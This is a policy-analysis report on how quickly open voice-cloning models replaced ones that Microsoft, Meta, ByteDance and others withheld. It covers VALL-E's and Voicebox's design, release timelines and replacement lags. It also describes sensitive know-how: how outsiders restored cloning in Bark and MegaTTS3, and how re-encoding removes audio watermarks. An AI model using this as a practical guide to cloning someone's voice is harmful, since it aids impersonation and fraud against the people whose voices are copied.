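# How quickly open models replace AI capabilities that developers withhold

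## What Voicebox and VALL-E do, and what withholding them meant

AI developers sometimes announce a model but decline to release it, saying that people could misuse it. Groups that work openly often release something similar later. Many of them publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. This pattern appears in image generation, language models, cybersecurity and synthetic speech, and it raises the question of what withholding a model achieves if others soon publish a similar one.

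Synthetic speech makes a good main case because two large companies withheld comparable systems but described them in detail. Microsoft presented VALL-E in January 2023, and Meta presented Voicebox that June. Both perform zero-shot voice cloning, which means imitating a speaker from a few seconds of audio without retraining the model. They were new in producing a good likeness from so little audio. Commercial cloning services already existed, but according to Freethink's *Microsoft's new AI needs just 3 seconds of audio*, some asked customers for hours of recordings. Others advertised five-second samples, but short samples tended to give robotic results.

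### How the cloning works

Both systems work in three stages. An audio encoder turns a recording of the speaker into numbers. A second model takes those numbers and a text and predicts the numbers for new speech. A decoder turns the prediction back into sound.

Digital audio at VALL-E's quality consists of 24,000 values a second, an awkwardly long sequence for a model to predict. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, therefore used EnCodec, an existing neural network that compresses audio. Its encoder cuts a recording into 75 frames a second and describes each frame with eight codes, each chosen from a list of 1,024. The first code gives a rough version of the sound, and each later code adds finer detail by correcting the error that remains. A three-second sample becomes a grid of 225 rows and eight columns, which is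 all the information VALL-E receives about the speaker's voice.

The middle stage resembles a chatbot continuing a text. VALL-E takes the sample's codes, the speech sounds (phonemes) in the sample and the phonemes of the sentence it is to speak. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, then predicts the first code of each new frame, one frame after another. With x for the phonemes, s for the sample's codes and c₁, c₂, c₃ for the new ones, the model learns

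p(c | x, s) = p(c₁ | x, s) × p(c₂ | c₁, x, s) × p(c₃ | c₁, c₂, x, s) × …

A second transformer adds the other seven codes of every frame in seven passes, each covering the whole sentence at once, and EnCodec's decoder turns the codes into audio. Because the sample comes at the start of the sequence, VALL-E generates speech as a continuation of that recording, and a plausible continuation keeps the same voice, room echo and emotion. When Wang and colleagues removed the sample from the first transformer, the number of word errors stayed the same, but the output sounded much less like the target speaker. Speaker similarity, a score that a speaker-recognition model computes for how close the output is to the target voice, fell from 0.585 to 0.236.

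Voicebox also clones voices, but does so by filling gaps in recordings. In *Voicebox*, Le, Vyas and colleagues describe how they hid at least 70 per cent of each training recording and trained the model to restore the missing stretch from the remaining audio and the full transcript. To clone a voice, a user places the sample beside a blank stretch and supplies the text for both. A small duration model predicts how long each phoneme should last, and the main model fills in the blank. Because it can use audio on both sides of a gap, Voicebox can also replace a misspoken word or a dog's bark in the middle of a recording.

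The filling-in uses a method called flow matching, which moves random noise towards speech in small steps. In training, the researchers blend noise with a real recording:

xₜ = (1 − t) × noise + t × speech

Here t is a random number between 0 and 1 (the full formula has a tiny extra constant). The network learns to predict the direction of travel, which is speech minus noise. To generate speech, it starts from pure noise at t = 0 and follows its predictions to t = 1. Fewer than ten steps give very good speech, and at its fastest setting Voicebox ran about 20 times faster than VALL-E.

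Le and colleagues encode audio for Voicebox with a standard formula that has no learned parts. The formula produces a spectrogram, which records the energy in 80 frequency bands a hundred times a second. A separate network called a vocoder turns the finished spectrogram into sound.

Both companies trained their models on audiobooks. Microsoft used 60,000 hours of English from about 7,000 speakers, transcribed by a speech recogniser. Comparable systems at the time used 600 hours or less. Meta trained an English Voicebox on 60,000 hours and a multilingual one on 50,000 hours in English, French, German, Spanish, Polish and Portuguese. VALL-E works from a three-second sample of a voice. Meta advertised two seconds for Voicebox, though the main tests in the paper use three.

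Judging by the results of Le and colleagues, anyone rebuilding such a model would need thousands of hours of audio to imitate a speaker closely, but far fewer to produce intelligible speech. They trained a reduced Voicebox on 60, 600, 6,000 and 60,000 hours. Speaker similarity rose from 0.15 to 0.42, 0.57 and 0.65. The word error rate (word errors that a speech recogniser makes on the generated audio, divided by the number of words intended) hardly changed, falling from 2.3 to 2.05 per cent.

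### What the companies published and what they kept

Withholding means that a developer builds and announces a model but decides not to release it, or one part of it. Microsoft withheld all of VALL-E and Meta withheld all of Voicebox, but both companies published their methods.

Microsoft published the VALL-E paper and a page of audio samples. The paper gives the size of the networks, the training data, the learning rate and the hardware, 16 graphics processors of a type already several years old. The Decoder's *Microsoft VALL-E offers text-to-speech synthesis with efficient voice cloning* reported at the time that the code was not available. Wang and colleagues name two risks, spoofing voice identification and impersonating a specific speaker, and add that someone could build a detector. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* repeats the two risks, asks that any real-world version include a way for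 speakers to approve the use of their voice, and labels the samples as being for research demonstration only. It does not state that the risks are why the model stayed in-house, so Microsoft's reasons are less clear than press coverage of "dangerous" voice AI might suggest. For VALL-E 2, the 2024 successor, Microsoft said it had "no plans" for a product or wider public access, but again did not explicitly link the decision to misuse.

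In *Introducing Voicebox*, its announcement of 16 June 2023, Meta wrote that it was keeping back the model and the code "at this time" "because of the potential risks of misuse". It shared audio samples and the research paper. The Independent's *Meta reveals new 'Voicebox' AI that is too risky to release* noted that Meta did not point to specific harms. Meta suggested that the model could let visually impaired people hear written messages in their friends' voices, a use it was forgoing at least for the moment.

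The paper also describes a detector, which Meta called "highly effective". Le and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real speech from Voicebox output, and it was right every time when the real speech came from original recordings. But it was most likely detecting traces that the vocoder leaves in any audio passed through it. When the researchers passed the real recordings through the same vocoder first, accuracy dropped to 91 per cent for clips in which Voicebox had generated nearly everything and 70 per cent for clips in which it had generated about a third. Le and colleagues attributed some of that drop to their crude way of averaging scores across a clip. Still, a detector that relies on one vocoder's traces may be of little use against a rival model that uses a different vocoder.

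Outsiders knew the method but lacked the trained parameters, the code and the computing time. Meta's training recordings were public-domain audiobooks, which others could also collect.

A developer can also release most of a voice cloner and withhold one part, most obviously the encoder. People can then generate speech in voices the developer has already encoded, but they cannot feed in a recording of someone new. Some later open speech models were released this way. Withholding the encoder would not have restricted anyone with the rest of VALL-E or Voicebox, because VALL-E's encoder was an off-the-shelf component and Voicebox's is a formula. The approach only works when the developer has trained its own encoder and nobody else has a copy.

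### Where a replacement comes from

A replacement is an openly available model or part, made by someone else, that does what the withheld one does. Replacements can arise in several ways, and a developer's withholding of information affects each differently.

The most direct replacement is a copy built from the published paper. A developer called lifeiteng wrote an unofficial version of VALL-E that can be trained on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. lifeiteng repeated Microsoft's warning about impersonation and refused to share trained models "to avoid abuse". But Plachtaa (2023), another GitHub developer, worked with a team to reproduce VALL-E X, Microsoft's multilingual extension of VALL-E, using lifeiteng's training code. On 14 August 2023 the team released the trained parameters under a licence that permits almost any use. The model needs a voice sample of three to ten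 seconds and runs on a card with six gigabytes of memory, which nearly every Nvidia card has.

Copies of this kind are rarely exact. Plachtaa, in *Demo of reproduced VALL-E X*, lists partly self-gathered training data and the absence of the original's speech-to-speech translation module. In *VALL E Revisited* (2024) another group rebuilt VALL-E from the paper with just 221 hours of speech. They had to shrink the second transformer and adjust its training to keep it stable, and then tune the sampling settings by trial and error. A paper leaves plenty of this sort of thing for the next team to rediscover. Well-resourced laboratories can manage it quickly, however. By the time of the Voicebox paper, Meta had re-implemented VALL-E for a speed comparison, and its version was the faster of the two. (A speed test requires the architecture and not necessarily a well-trained model, and Meta's version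 was not an open release in any case.)

TorToise is the clearest early example of a model developed independently of the withheld one. *Better speech synthesis through scaling* (Betker, 2023) describes how Betker trained it alone over a year on eight consumer graphics cards, using 896 hours from public datasets and 49,000 hours of audiobooks and podcasts scraped from the internet. TorToise imitates a speaker's voice from one or more clips, and its code and parameters are open. Betker was inspired by the image generator DALL-E. The paper dates from May 2023, so a year of training must have begun well before Microsoft announced VALL-E, and no decision about VALL-E's release could have prevented TorToise.

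Rebuilding a part is a narrower job, because the developer has released everything except, say, the encoder. Outsiders need to train only the missing piece, and they can test it against the rest of the model.

The last route is a paid service, which doesn't count as a replacement because it isn't open. It still matters here because a person who wants to clone a voice may not care about downloading parameters. According to Futurism's *Series of Un4Chanate Events*, the start-up ElevenLabs released a beta of its voice generator on 23 January 2023, the same month as the VALL-E paper. ForkLog reported that the tool required a sample longer than a minute, which made it weaker than VALL-E in that respect. The owner of a service can also ban users and change the rules, which nobody can do with an open model that people have already downloaded.

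### Measuring the lag

The replacement lag is the time from the announcement of a withheld capability to the first open replacement that meets a stated standard. If one already existed, the lag is zero. The lag depends mostly on the standard chosen, as VALL-E's case illustrates. The examples below give upper limits on the lag, because an earlier release may have met the same standard.

| Standard | Example that meets it | Lag after VALL-E's announcement |
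|---|---|---|
| Open model that imitates speakers it was not trained on | YourTTS | Zero |
| Open model trained on a comparable amount of audio | TorToise, described by Betker | Four months at most |
| Open code for VALL-E's design | lifeiteng | Seven months at most |
| Open trained parameters for a model of the VALL-E family | Plachtaa | About seven months |

The zero in the first row comes from Microsoft's own experiments. Wang and colleagues used YourTTS as their baseline, running it from parameters that its developers had already released. It scored much lower than VALL-E on speaker similarity, 0.337 against 0.580, so the lag is zero only if an open model doesn't have to match VALL-E's quality. Measuring the lag to equal quality would require benchmark scores and listening tests as well as release dates. The seven months in the last row are counted from VALL-E's announcement. VALL-E X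 came out later, so the lag from its own announcement was shorter.

Whether withholding made anyone safer depends on three quantities. The first is the length of the lag, and the second is how much of it the developer's decision caused. If Microsoft had posted VALL-E's parameters in January 2023, people would have had them seven months before Plachtaa's, which suggests that the decision caused the whole delay by that standard. But crediting the delay to caution assumes that Microsoft would otherwise have released the model. It might have kept the model private for commercial reasons anyway, and its published statements do not show whether it would have.

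Announcing a model may also shorten the delay that withholding it creates. Writing about VALL-E 2 in *Import AI 377*, Clark (2024) argued that a technology sometimes spreads less through distribution of the original research than through "just showing that something can be done". The VALL-E copies fit that view, since both developers started from Microsoft's paper, but TorToise does not. To tell how much the announcement sped things up, one would need to know how many projects were already under way.

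The lag between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability is a preparation window, in which banks can stop relying on voice identification, for example, or researchers can build better detectors. If nobody uses the window, a long delay mostly postpones the harm, though that still helps the people who would have been its first victims. The window can also close early if another company releases a similar tool. ElevenLabs acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases" on 30 January 2023, a week after opening its beta and more than six months before Plachtaa's copy appeared. AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) reported that the forum 4chan was full of celebrity voices reciting slurs, and that many of the posts mentioned ElevenLabs' tool.

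## Open voice-cloning models released after VALL-E and Voicebox

Plachtaa's copy of VALL-E X was one of many open voice cloners, and not the first. The table lists the open releases most relevant to VALL-E and Voicebox. The fourth column, on trained weights (a model's trained parameters), matters most. Code without weights is of little use to someone who just wants to clone a voice, because they would have to find thousands of hours of recordings and pay for the training.

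| Date | Release | Builder | Trained weights (licence, where stated) | Relation to the withheld models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | TorToise | James Betker, a hobbyist | Yes | Independent |
| January 2023 | enhuiz's VALL-E code | Hobbyist | No | Copy of VALL-E |
| Early 2023 | lifeiteng's VALL-E code | Independent developer | No, on principle | Copy of VALL-E |
| April 2023 | Bark | Suno, a start-up | Yes (non-commercial, then MIT) | Own design that drew on the VALL-E paper |
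| August 2023 | VALL-E X copy | Plachtaa and a small team | Yes (MIT) | Copy of VALL-E X |
| November 2023 | XTTS-v2 | Coqui, a start-up | Yes | Built on TorToise |
| March 2024 | VoiceCraft | University-led team | Yes | Own design, same broad type as VALL-E |
| October 2024 | F5-TTS | Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partners | Yes | Descends from Voicebox |
| January 2026 | Qwen3-TTS | Alibaba | Yes (Apache 2.0) | Own design |
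| November 2026 | ZONOS3-Mini | Zyphra, a start-up | Yes | Own design |

YourTTS, the open model Microsoft used as its baseline, is older than everything in the table. Its paper dates from December 2021, and Coqui later offered it in the same free toolkit as TorToise and XTTS.

### TorToise, ten months before VALL-E

The lag of up to four months for TorToise is calculated from the date of Betker's paper, but the model is much older. In *DALL E for TTS* (2022), a February blog post, Betker announced the model and promised weights within weeks, but declined to publish the training recordings because some lacked permissive licences. On 10 March, in *Tortoise TTS Update* (2022), Betker added a script that downloads the weights automatically and a notebook for running the model on Google's hardware. The public could therefore download a voice cloner about ten months before Microsoft described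 VALL-E.

Whether TorToiSe counts as a replacement for VALL-E is debatable. On the project page, *TorToiSe* (2022), Betker asks for at least three clips of about ten seconds each, or at least half a minute in total, whereas VALL-E needs three seconds. TorToiSe was also very slow, taking two minutes to generate a medium-length sentence on a K80, an ageing data-centre graphics card. Betker thought its imitations of public figures would not fool most people. It counts as a replacement if the standard is only that a stranger can download something that imitates a given person, but not if the model must work from "a few seconds of audio".

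Betker had wondered whether the project was ethical but released it, together with a detector. One reason was that Betker, a self-described tinkerer, had built it on a computer worth about $15,000, so "any motivated corporation or state can as well". Within a year Microsoft had built something better. Betker withheld some details of the training, explaining to a user in *unable to load the fine-tuned model* that they were missing because further training on about an hour of someone's speech could reproduce almost any voice nearly perfectly. The restriction lasted until early 2023, when 152334h reported in *Why can TorToiSe be fine-tuned?* that the missing component was public after all.

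### Unofficial versions of VALL-E

Programmers began to copy VALL-E within a week of Microsoft's paper, which is dated 5 January 2023. On 11 January enhuiz (2023), a GitHub developer, started a project called *An unofficial PyTorch implementation of VALL-E*. By 17 January the project had training code for both of VALL-E's transformers and a command for generating speech, but a trained model was still on its to-do list.

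Training took far longer than writing the code. In August 2023 another hobbyist, who maintained a later project with the same name, was still trying to get a decent model out of it and described it as "quite the beast to properly feed". A further version of that project did include weights, but warned that they were not yet good enough to clone a voice without additional training. A list of releases that only recorded whether weights existed would count them as a replacement. *VALL E Revisited* describes a related problem in which the academic researchers found it hard to judge how far training had progressed and had to devise their own accuracy measure.

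lifeiteng had published training code without trained models. Plachtaa's team did the opposite, and saw no need to publish training code because theirs did not differ from lifeiteng's. Between them they put everything in public view. lifeiteng's refusal therefore had a limited effect, although it probably cost would-be users some months. It's also unclear how much lifeiteng had to withhold. The project page carried an appeal for money to pay for cloud computing, which suggests that a full-scale model may have been out of reach anyway.

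Plachtaa's team chose to copy VALL-E X. *Speak Foreign Languages with Your Own Voice*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, describes how that model takes speech in one language and text in another and predicts the codes for the same voice speaking the second language. VALL-E X appeared two months after VALL-E, according to Slator's *Microsoft VALL-E X Voice Replicator*, so the copy followed VALL-E X by about five months. Plachtaa's version handles English, Chinese and Japanese, and the voice sample and generated speech together must fit within 22 seconds.

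### Bark, XTTS and VoiceCraft

Suno released Bark on 20 April 2023, three and a half months after the VALL-E paper. It generates speech, music and sound effects from text. Suno wrote in the original documentation for *Bark* that the model could fully clone voices, but that users would be limited to a fixed set of synthetic ones "to mitigate misuse of this technology". Because Suno had published the weights, outsiders could work on restoring the ability. By 19 May, GitMylo (2023) had uploaded a small model for this purpose in *bark-voice-cloning*. Coqui TTS, in its documentation for *Bark*, credits GitMylo and another developer, serp-ai, with making cloning work.

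With GitMylo's addition, Bark gave the public a downloadable voice cloner about four and a half months after VALL-E and nearly three months before Plachtaa's copy. Suno's developers thanked the VALL-E paper and Google's paper on AudioLM, a similar system, for making Bark possible, but they did not use phonemes and trained a model of their own design.

*XTTS* (Casanova, Davis and colleagues, 2024) builds on a different model, TorToise, and adapts it for 16 languages because VALL-E X and Voicebox covered only a few widely spoken ones. The second version of XTTS came out on 6 November 2023. TorToise was itself developed from an image generator, so this line of models would probably exist even if Microsoft and Meta had published nothing about theirs. MyShell, another start-up, released a voice-cloning model called OpenVoice around the end of 2023.

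VoiceCraft, which followed in March 2024, is closer to Voicebox because it can edit recorded speech as well as clone voices. It edits by removing a stretch of audio codes and generating replacements. *DiFlow-TTS* (2025), a paper that uses VoiceCraft for comparison, reports that VoiceCraft was trained on 9,000 hours from GigaSpeech, a public collection. Meta used more than six times as much for the English Voicebox.

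### From Voicebox to F5-TTS

The table has no equivalent of Plachtaa's copy for Voicebox. A major open release instead built on E2 TTS, a simplified version of Voicebox's method that Microsoft researchers described in June 2024. E2 TTS drops Voicebox's phonemes and duration model. It pads the plain letters of the text with filler symbols until the text is as long as the spectrogram, and the network learns where in the spectrogram each letter belongs.

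In *F5-TTS*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024) had to rebuild E2 TTS before they could improve on it. It learned slowly and made serious mistakes. Throughout training, a small version trained on 945 hours of Mandarin got more than half the words wrong in about 7 per cent of test sentences. Generating several attempts and choosing the best did not help. They blamed the way E2 TTS joins text to audio, which involves padding the text with filler until it is as long as the spectrogram. At their settings a spectrogram has about 94 frames a second, so if a ten-second clip contains 150 letters, nearly 800 of the roughly 940 text positions hold filler.

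F5-TTS has two main changes. It first passes the text through a few layers of its own, which gives the network a chance to organise the letters before it has to match them to sound. The second change affects only the generation of speech. Chen and colleagues argue that the early part of the path from noise (t = 0) to speech (t = 1) settles the outline of the speech, including which words fall where, while the later part adds detail. So they take smaller steps at the start. If u is a position on an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 1, their default setting works out as

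t = 1 − cos(πu / 2)

When u = 0.5, t is only 0.29, so the model spends half its steps on the first 29 per cent of the path. Anyone can apply this schedule to an existing flow-matching model without retraining it.

Much of the rest of F5-TTS comes from Voicebox. Both models are trained to fill in hidden parts of a recording, with at least 70 per cent of each recording hidden. F5-TTS also follows Meta's paper on details such as how often to leave out the voice sample during training, and it is almost the same size, with 336 million parameters to Voicebox's 330 million. But Chen and colleagues also trace the filling-in task to a 2022 paper on a system called A3T, so part of the method was public before Meta announced Voicebox.

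The team came from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the University of Cambridge and a research institute of the carmaker Geely. Training took a little over a week on eight A100 graphics processors, which are common in data centres, for a total of at least about 1,350 processor-hours. In their ethics statement, Chen and colleagues warn that the model could be used to spoof voice identification, one of the risks Microsoft had named for VALL-E. They call watermarks and a detection model imperative, but still published the code and weights.

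### What published methods and open parts contributed

The first developers to copy VALL-E could start so quickly because Meta had already published EnCodec, which supplied two of VALL-E's three stages. enhuiz, Plachtaa's team and Suno all used it. EnCodec's licence ruled out commercial use, and enhuiz reminded users to observe it. Suno at first had to put the same limit on Bark, though it was willing to allow commercial use of its own models. According to its list of updates, Suno moved Bark to the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, on 1 May 2023.

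Developers soon stopped depending on EnCodec. Sixteen days after Plachtaa's release, the team adopted a contributor's change that improved the sound by replacing EnCodec's decoder with Vocos, an open vocoder. F5-TTS also uses Vocos. The larger projects of 2026 trained their own codecs.

Open language models later made the middle stage easier too. *TaDiCodec* (2025) lists several open voice cloners whose developers trained an existing small text model to predict speech codes. CosyVoice 2 and SparkTTS started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Llasa from Meta's Llama 3.2, and Ints from Microsoft's Phi-3.5. Microsoft and Meta had withheld their own voice cloners but published general-purpose models that helped other people build voice cloners. Those models can't imitate a voice without further training, which may be why the companies' warnings about speech misuse didn't affect their release.

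The third ingredient was recorded speech. Microsoft trained VALL-E X on speech from open collections, according to Slator, so secrecy about data was never much of an obstacle. F5-TTS used about 95,000 hours of English and Chinese from Emilia, which *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) describes as an open dataset based on YouTube. MaskGCT, another open voice-cloning model from 2024, used 100,000 hours from the same dataset. The Emilia paper came out in July 2024, a month after E2 TTS and three months before F5-TTS. This timing suggests that the lack of a simpler recipe and convenient data delayed an open successor to Voicebox at least as much as the lack of Meta's weights did. The timing is not conclusive, because tens of thousands of hours of public-domain audiobooks were available throughout.

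Keeping a model's method secret may delay a copy more than keeping its weights secret does. VALL-E's paper specified the network, the data and the training settings, and unofficial code appeared in six days. ByteDance gave less detail about Seed-TTS, a closed voice cloner it described in June 2024. Chen and colleagues noted that Seed-TTS had excellent results and seemed to use a similar strategy to E2 TTS, but that its developers had not explained the model in detail. They also put its training data at several million hours. More than a year later, *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* still singled it out among the leading models that the public could not obtain. However, Seed-TTS also needed far more data than VALL-E, which could explain the lack of a copy, and one case cannot separate the two explanations. Other developers may also have matched what Seed-TTS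 can do without copying it.

### The models of 2025 and 2026

After 2024, open speech models came out so often that it makes little sense to pair each one with a withheld predecessor. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a comparison of voice systems, lists nine open-weight models released between March 2025 (CSM-1B) and June 2026 (Higgs Audio v3). Microsoft released one of the nine, VibeVoice.

Qwen3-TTS is the most notable of these models for comparison with VALL-E. Alibaba's Qwen Team released it on 22 January 2026, just over three years after Microsoft's paper. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes cloning voices in ten languages from three seconds of audio, the same sample length as VALL-E. The team trained the models on more than five million hours of speech, over 80 times as much as Microsoft used. The release includes every part of the cloning process, and the Apache 2.0 licence lets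 anyone use, change and sell the models and their two codecs.

The larger model is a 4.54-gigabyte download, and a free demonstration runs in a web browser. The programmer Willison tried it with a recording of himself and, in *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*, stressed that anyone with a graphics card and a few gigabytes of memory could now clone a voice. Owners of a suitable card had been able to do so since TorToise if they had half a minute of speech and were willing to wait, but by 2026 it took less effort.

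ZONOS3-Mini, from November 2026, lowers the hardware requirements further. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues designed it for laptops and phones (*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, 2026). It has 886 million parameters but uses only about 100 million at each step, because part of the network selects a few specialised sections to run. Its codec also reduces the amount of processing, using 15 frames for each second of sound compared with VALL-E's 75. The compressed versions take up 0.66 to 1.03 gigabytes. On a Pixel 9 phone, the model generates speech in real time and starts speaking within 0.8 seconds.

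Zyphra published everything needed to run and adapt the model, including the training code and the network that turns a voice sample into numbers. Users can either use that network or directly feed in the sample as encoded by the separate codec. The release leaves out only the training recordings, 6.1 million hours from public and private collections. For comparison, Clark and colleagues ran eleven other systems, nine of them from 2026, on the same tests.

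Voice cloning may also start to appear in models that nobody built for it. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) took a model that generates video with sound from a description but had no way to control whose voice spoke. They added one simple layer to the audio part and trained it for a comparatively short time, after which the model could imitate a speaker from a short recording. If this works generally, any open video model with good speech could become a voice cloner with little extra work, and a developer who withheld only dedicated speech models would leave other ways to clone voices.

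### How the lag depends on the model accepted

Under the weakest standard, a replacement is any voice-cloning model that anyone can download. The next table uses this standard to measure the lag between each withheld model and the open models above, counting from 5 January 2023 for VALL-E and 16 June 2023 for Voicebox. Each row shows the lag if a reader rejects all the replacements in the rows above it.

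| First model accepted as a replacement | Lag after VALL-E | Lag after Voicebox |
|---|---|---|
| TorToise | Zero | Zero |
| Bark with GitMylo's addition | 4½ months | Zero |
| Plachtaa's VALL-E X | 7 months | 2 months |
| XTTS-v2 | 10 months | 5 months |
| VoiceCraft | 15 months | 9 months |
| F5-TTS | 21 months | 16 months |

The most defensible figure for VALL-E is probably seven months and nine days, because Plachtaa's model has the same design and works from a similarly short sample. Four and a half months or zero are better figures for a reader who cares more about misuse than about whether the open model shares VALL-E's design.

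Voicebox shows a weakness of the standard. Once one open model has met it, every withheld model announced afterwards has a lag of zero, however good that model is. When Meta announced Voicebox, TorToise had been available for fifteen months and GitMylo's addition to Bark for four weeks, so Meta could keep only Voicebox's improvements from the public, such as its speed and its ability to repair the middle of a recording. The lag is nine months at most if measured to VoiceCraft, which can also edit recordings, and about sixteen months if measured to F5-TTS, which also uses the filling-in method with flow matching. Somebody who wants to fake a phone call has no reason to care about the method, so the sixteen-month figure is a better measure of how quickly a technique spread than of how soon a dangerous tool became available.

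Release dates also don't show how good the models are, which is hard to determine even with tests. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak et al., 2026) compared Qwen3-TTS with three other open models, XTTS-v2, F5-TTS and Chatterbox, on several kinds of speech, from read text to air-traffic control. Automatic measures ranked the models differently from human listeners. The kind of speech accounted for four times as much of the variation in results as the choice of model. An open model could therefore be an adequate replacement for a withheld one in audiobooks but a poor one in emotional phone calls.

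The number of people who used each model is even less certain. Hugging Face, the website that hosts TorToise's weights, does not track downloads of them. Even a full count of downloads would leave out people who got a copy from someone else or used the model through a web service, and it would not distinguish audiobook hobbyists from fraudsters.

These lags, too, are upper limits, because earlier releases are easy to miss. GitMylo's addition was a small file on a hosting site, with no paper or press release, but counting it shortens the lag for VALL-E by almost three months. Private copies are even harder to find. If someone trained a good VALL-E in the spring of 2023 and kept the weights private, as lifeiteng did, a list of public weights would not include it.

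The withheld models clearly prompted only some of the open ones. TorToise came before VALL-E and XTTS grew out of TorToise, so those two owe little or nothing to VALL-E. Suno's developers acknowledged a debt to the VALL-E paper, but they had other sources and might have built Bark anyway. The withheld models certainly prompted the unofficial versions. Plachtaa's team said they took on the work because Microsoft had published a paper without code or trained models, so Microsoft's decision to withhold the model after describing it in detail was part of what led them to release one.

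## Open releases with one part missing, and how long the part stayed missing

Suno's attempt to limit Bark to preset voices lasted only a month. Several developers have since restricted their voice cloners more firmly by publishing most of the model but leaving out the encoder or a similar part, so it can't take in a stranger's voice.

People who want a voice for a navigation app or an audiobook rarely need a particular person's voice, so they lose very little when an open speech model is released without the part that clones voices. Whether leaving it out also stops impersonators depends on how soon an outsider builds the missing part and whether another open model can already clone voices.

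### MegaTTS3

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released MegaTTS3 on 22 March 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The paper *MegaTTS 3* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) had described its design about a month earlier. The model speaks English and Chinese and can switch between them within a sentence. Its main network has only 450 million parameters, and it can run without a graphics card, though a clip may then take about 30 seconds to generate.

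ByteDance withheld the parameters of the audio encoder, citing "security issues" without elaborating in the model's documentation. The phrase could refer to software flaws or to criminal uses of cloned voices. ByteDance probably meant misuse, because it offered to encode users' recordings after checking them for "safety issues".

Without the encoder, a user needs two files for each speaker: a recording and the numbers that ByteDance's encoder produced from it. ByteDance supplied some of these pairs and promised more for common speech benchmarks. Researchers could also submit clips of up to 24 seconds to a queue. If a clip passed the check, ByteDance would add the encoded version to the same public folder as the others, where anyone could use it. A volunteer who agreed to take part in one experiment would therefore also be letting strangers imitate their voice.

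Some users objected to the encoder being withheld. In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, twpc argued that outsiders could find and fix vulnerabilities if ByteDance published it, and that withholding it made the model harder to study. The first argument is a standard one for open software, but it doesn't fit this case well, because a fraudster who clones a voice is using the software as designed, not exploiting a flaw that someone could fix. The second is more persuasive, since nobody outside ByteDance could test the model on their own recordings without asking permission.

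The developer ACoderPassBy then supplied an encoder. *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning*, an online demonstration that accepts visitors' recordings, credits this developer with making cloning possible. The encoder was in use by about July 2025, roughly four months after ByteDance's release. The month is uncertain, but the demonstration was running by September, so the lag was at most about six months. The demonstration's maker heard about the encoder from someone on the chat service Discord, which suggests that such parts can circulate with little publicity.

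The maker also called the result "by no means the best voice cloning solution" and advised visitors to try several. Many others were available. F5-TTS, which also handles English and Chinese, had been out for five months with its encoding step intact when ByteDance released MegaTTS3, so people could already clone voices in either language without MegaTTS3.

### Kyutai TTS

Kyutai, a non-profit research laboratory in Paris, released Kyutai TTS on 3 July 2025. The model has 1.8 billion parameters and generates speech in English and French. It can start producing audio before it has received the whole text, which makes it useful for voice assistants that generate their answers piece by piece. Its licence allows commercial use if users credit Kyutai.

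Given a ten-second sample, the full Kyutai TTS system imitates a speaker's voice, intonation and mannerisms, as well as the quality of the recording. Kyutai's audio codec, Mimi, was already public, including its encoder, but the system takes the speaker's identity from a separate voice-embedding model that Kyutai did not release. Kyutai said it withheld this model "to ensure people's voices are only cloned consensually" and, in its release announcement, "to prevent abuse".

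Kyutai also explained why it had not relied on watermarks, which are faint signals in generated audio that a detector can find but listeners don't notice. It said that anyone running an open model can easily switch the watermark off because they control the code. In Kyutai's early experiments, encoding the audio with Mimi and decoding it again also removed every watermark then in use in speech models.

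The objection about switching off the watermark applies to any open model. The experimental claim is harder to assess, because the model card does not name the watermarks or give any figures. Watermarks still have some use, since a careless prankster may leave the signal in place, but together the two objections explain why Kyutai preferred a restriction that users can't turn off. Getting round it means building a working substitute for the missing network, which takes far more skill than deleting a line of code.

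Users could still choose from hundreds of voices, which Kyutai had prepared from public speech collections. They could also suggest more collections or donate their own voices. Donors can remain anonymous, which makes it harder to confirm that a donated voice is the donor's own.

Other open models could already clone voices, including Chatterbox, Dia and CSM, which Kyutai tested for its release page. On English news articles, CSM scored higher than Kyutai TTS for speaker similarity (82.5 against 77.1) but made nearly twice as many word errors. Chatterbox scored 70.3 for similarity and Dia 69.7. An impersonator working in English therefore lost little without Kyutai's voice-embedding model.

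No outside replacement for that model is known, but Kyutai released a different voice cloner, Pocket TTS, on 13 January 2026, a little over six months after Kyutai TTS. People who run it on their own computers can clone a voice from any recording. Kyutai's *Pocket TTS* describes a 100-million-parameter model that needs no graphics card. On a MacBook Air, it generates speech about six times faster than real time. It spoke only English at first, but according to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* it gained five more languages in April.

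As a safeguard for Pocket TTS, Kyutai requires users to log in to obtain the model and forbids them to clone a voice without "explicit and lawful consent". Users, rather than Kyutai, are now responsible for checking consent. Kyutai had rejected watermarks partly because users could switch them off, but users can ignore a licence condition just as easily.

Pocket TTS doesn't count as a replacement, because it came from Kyutai, the developer that had withheld the capability. It looks more like a change of policy, and only a partial one, since Kyutai still adds voices to the larger model through donations. Perhaps Kyutai decided that one more small voice cloner would make little difference by January 2026, when many others were available.

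### Voxtral TTS

The French company Mistral released Voxtral TTS on 26 March 2026. The model has about four billion parameters, speaks nine languages and can imitate a voice from three seconds of audio. Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026) is dated 23 March, but SiliconANGLE's *Mistral releases an open-weights ‘speaking’ AI model with Voxtral TTS* (2026) reported the launch on 26 March as that day's news, and Mistral submitted its research paper the same day.

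The downloadable version cannot take in a new voice because Mistral left out the encoder half of the codec. vLLM's *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, a guide to running the model with a popular open-source program, warns that supplying a recording produces an error about missing encoder weights.

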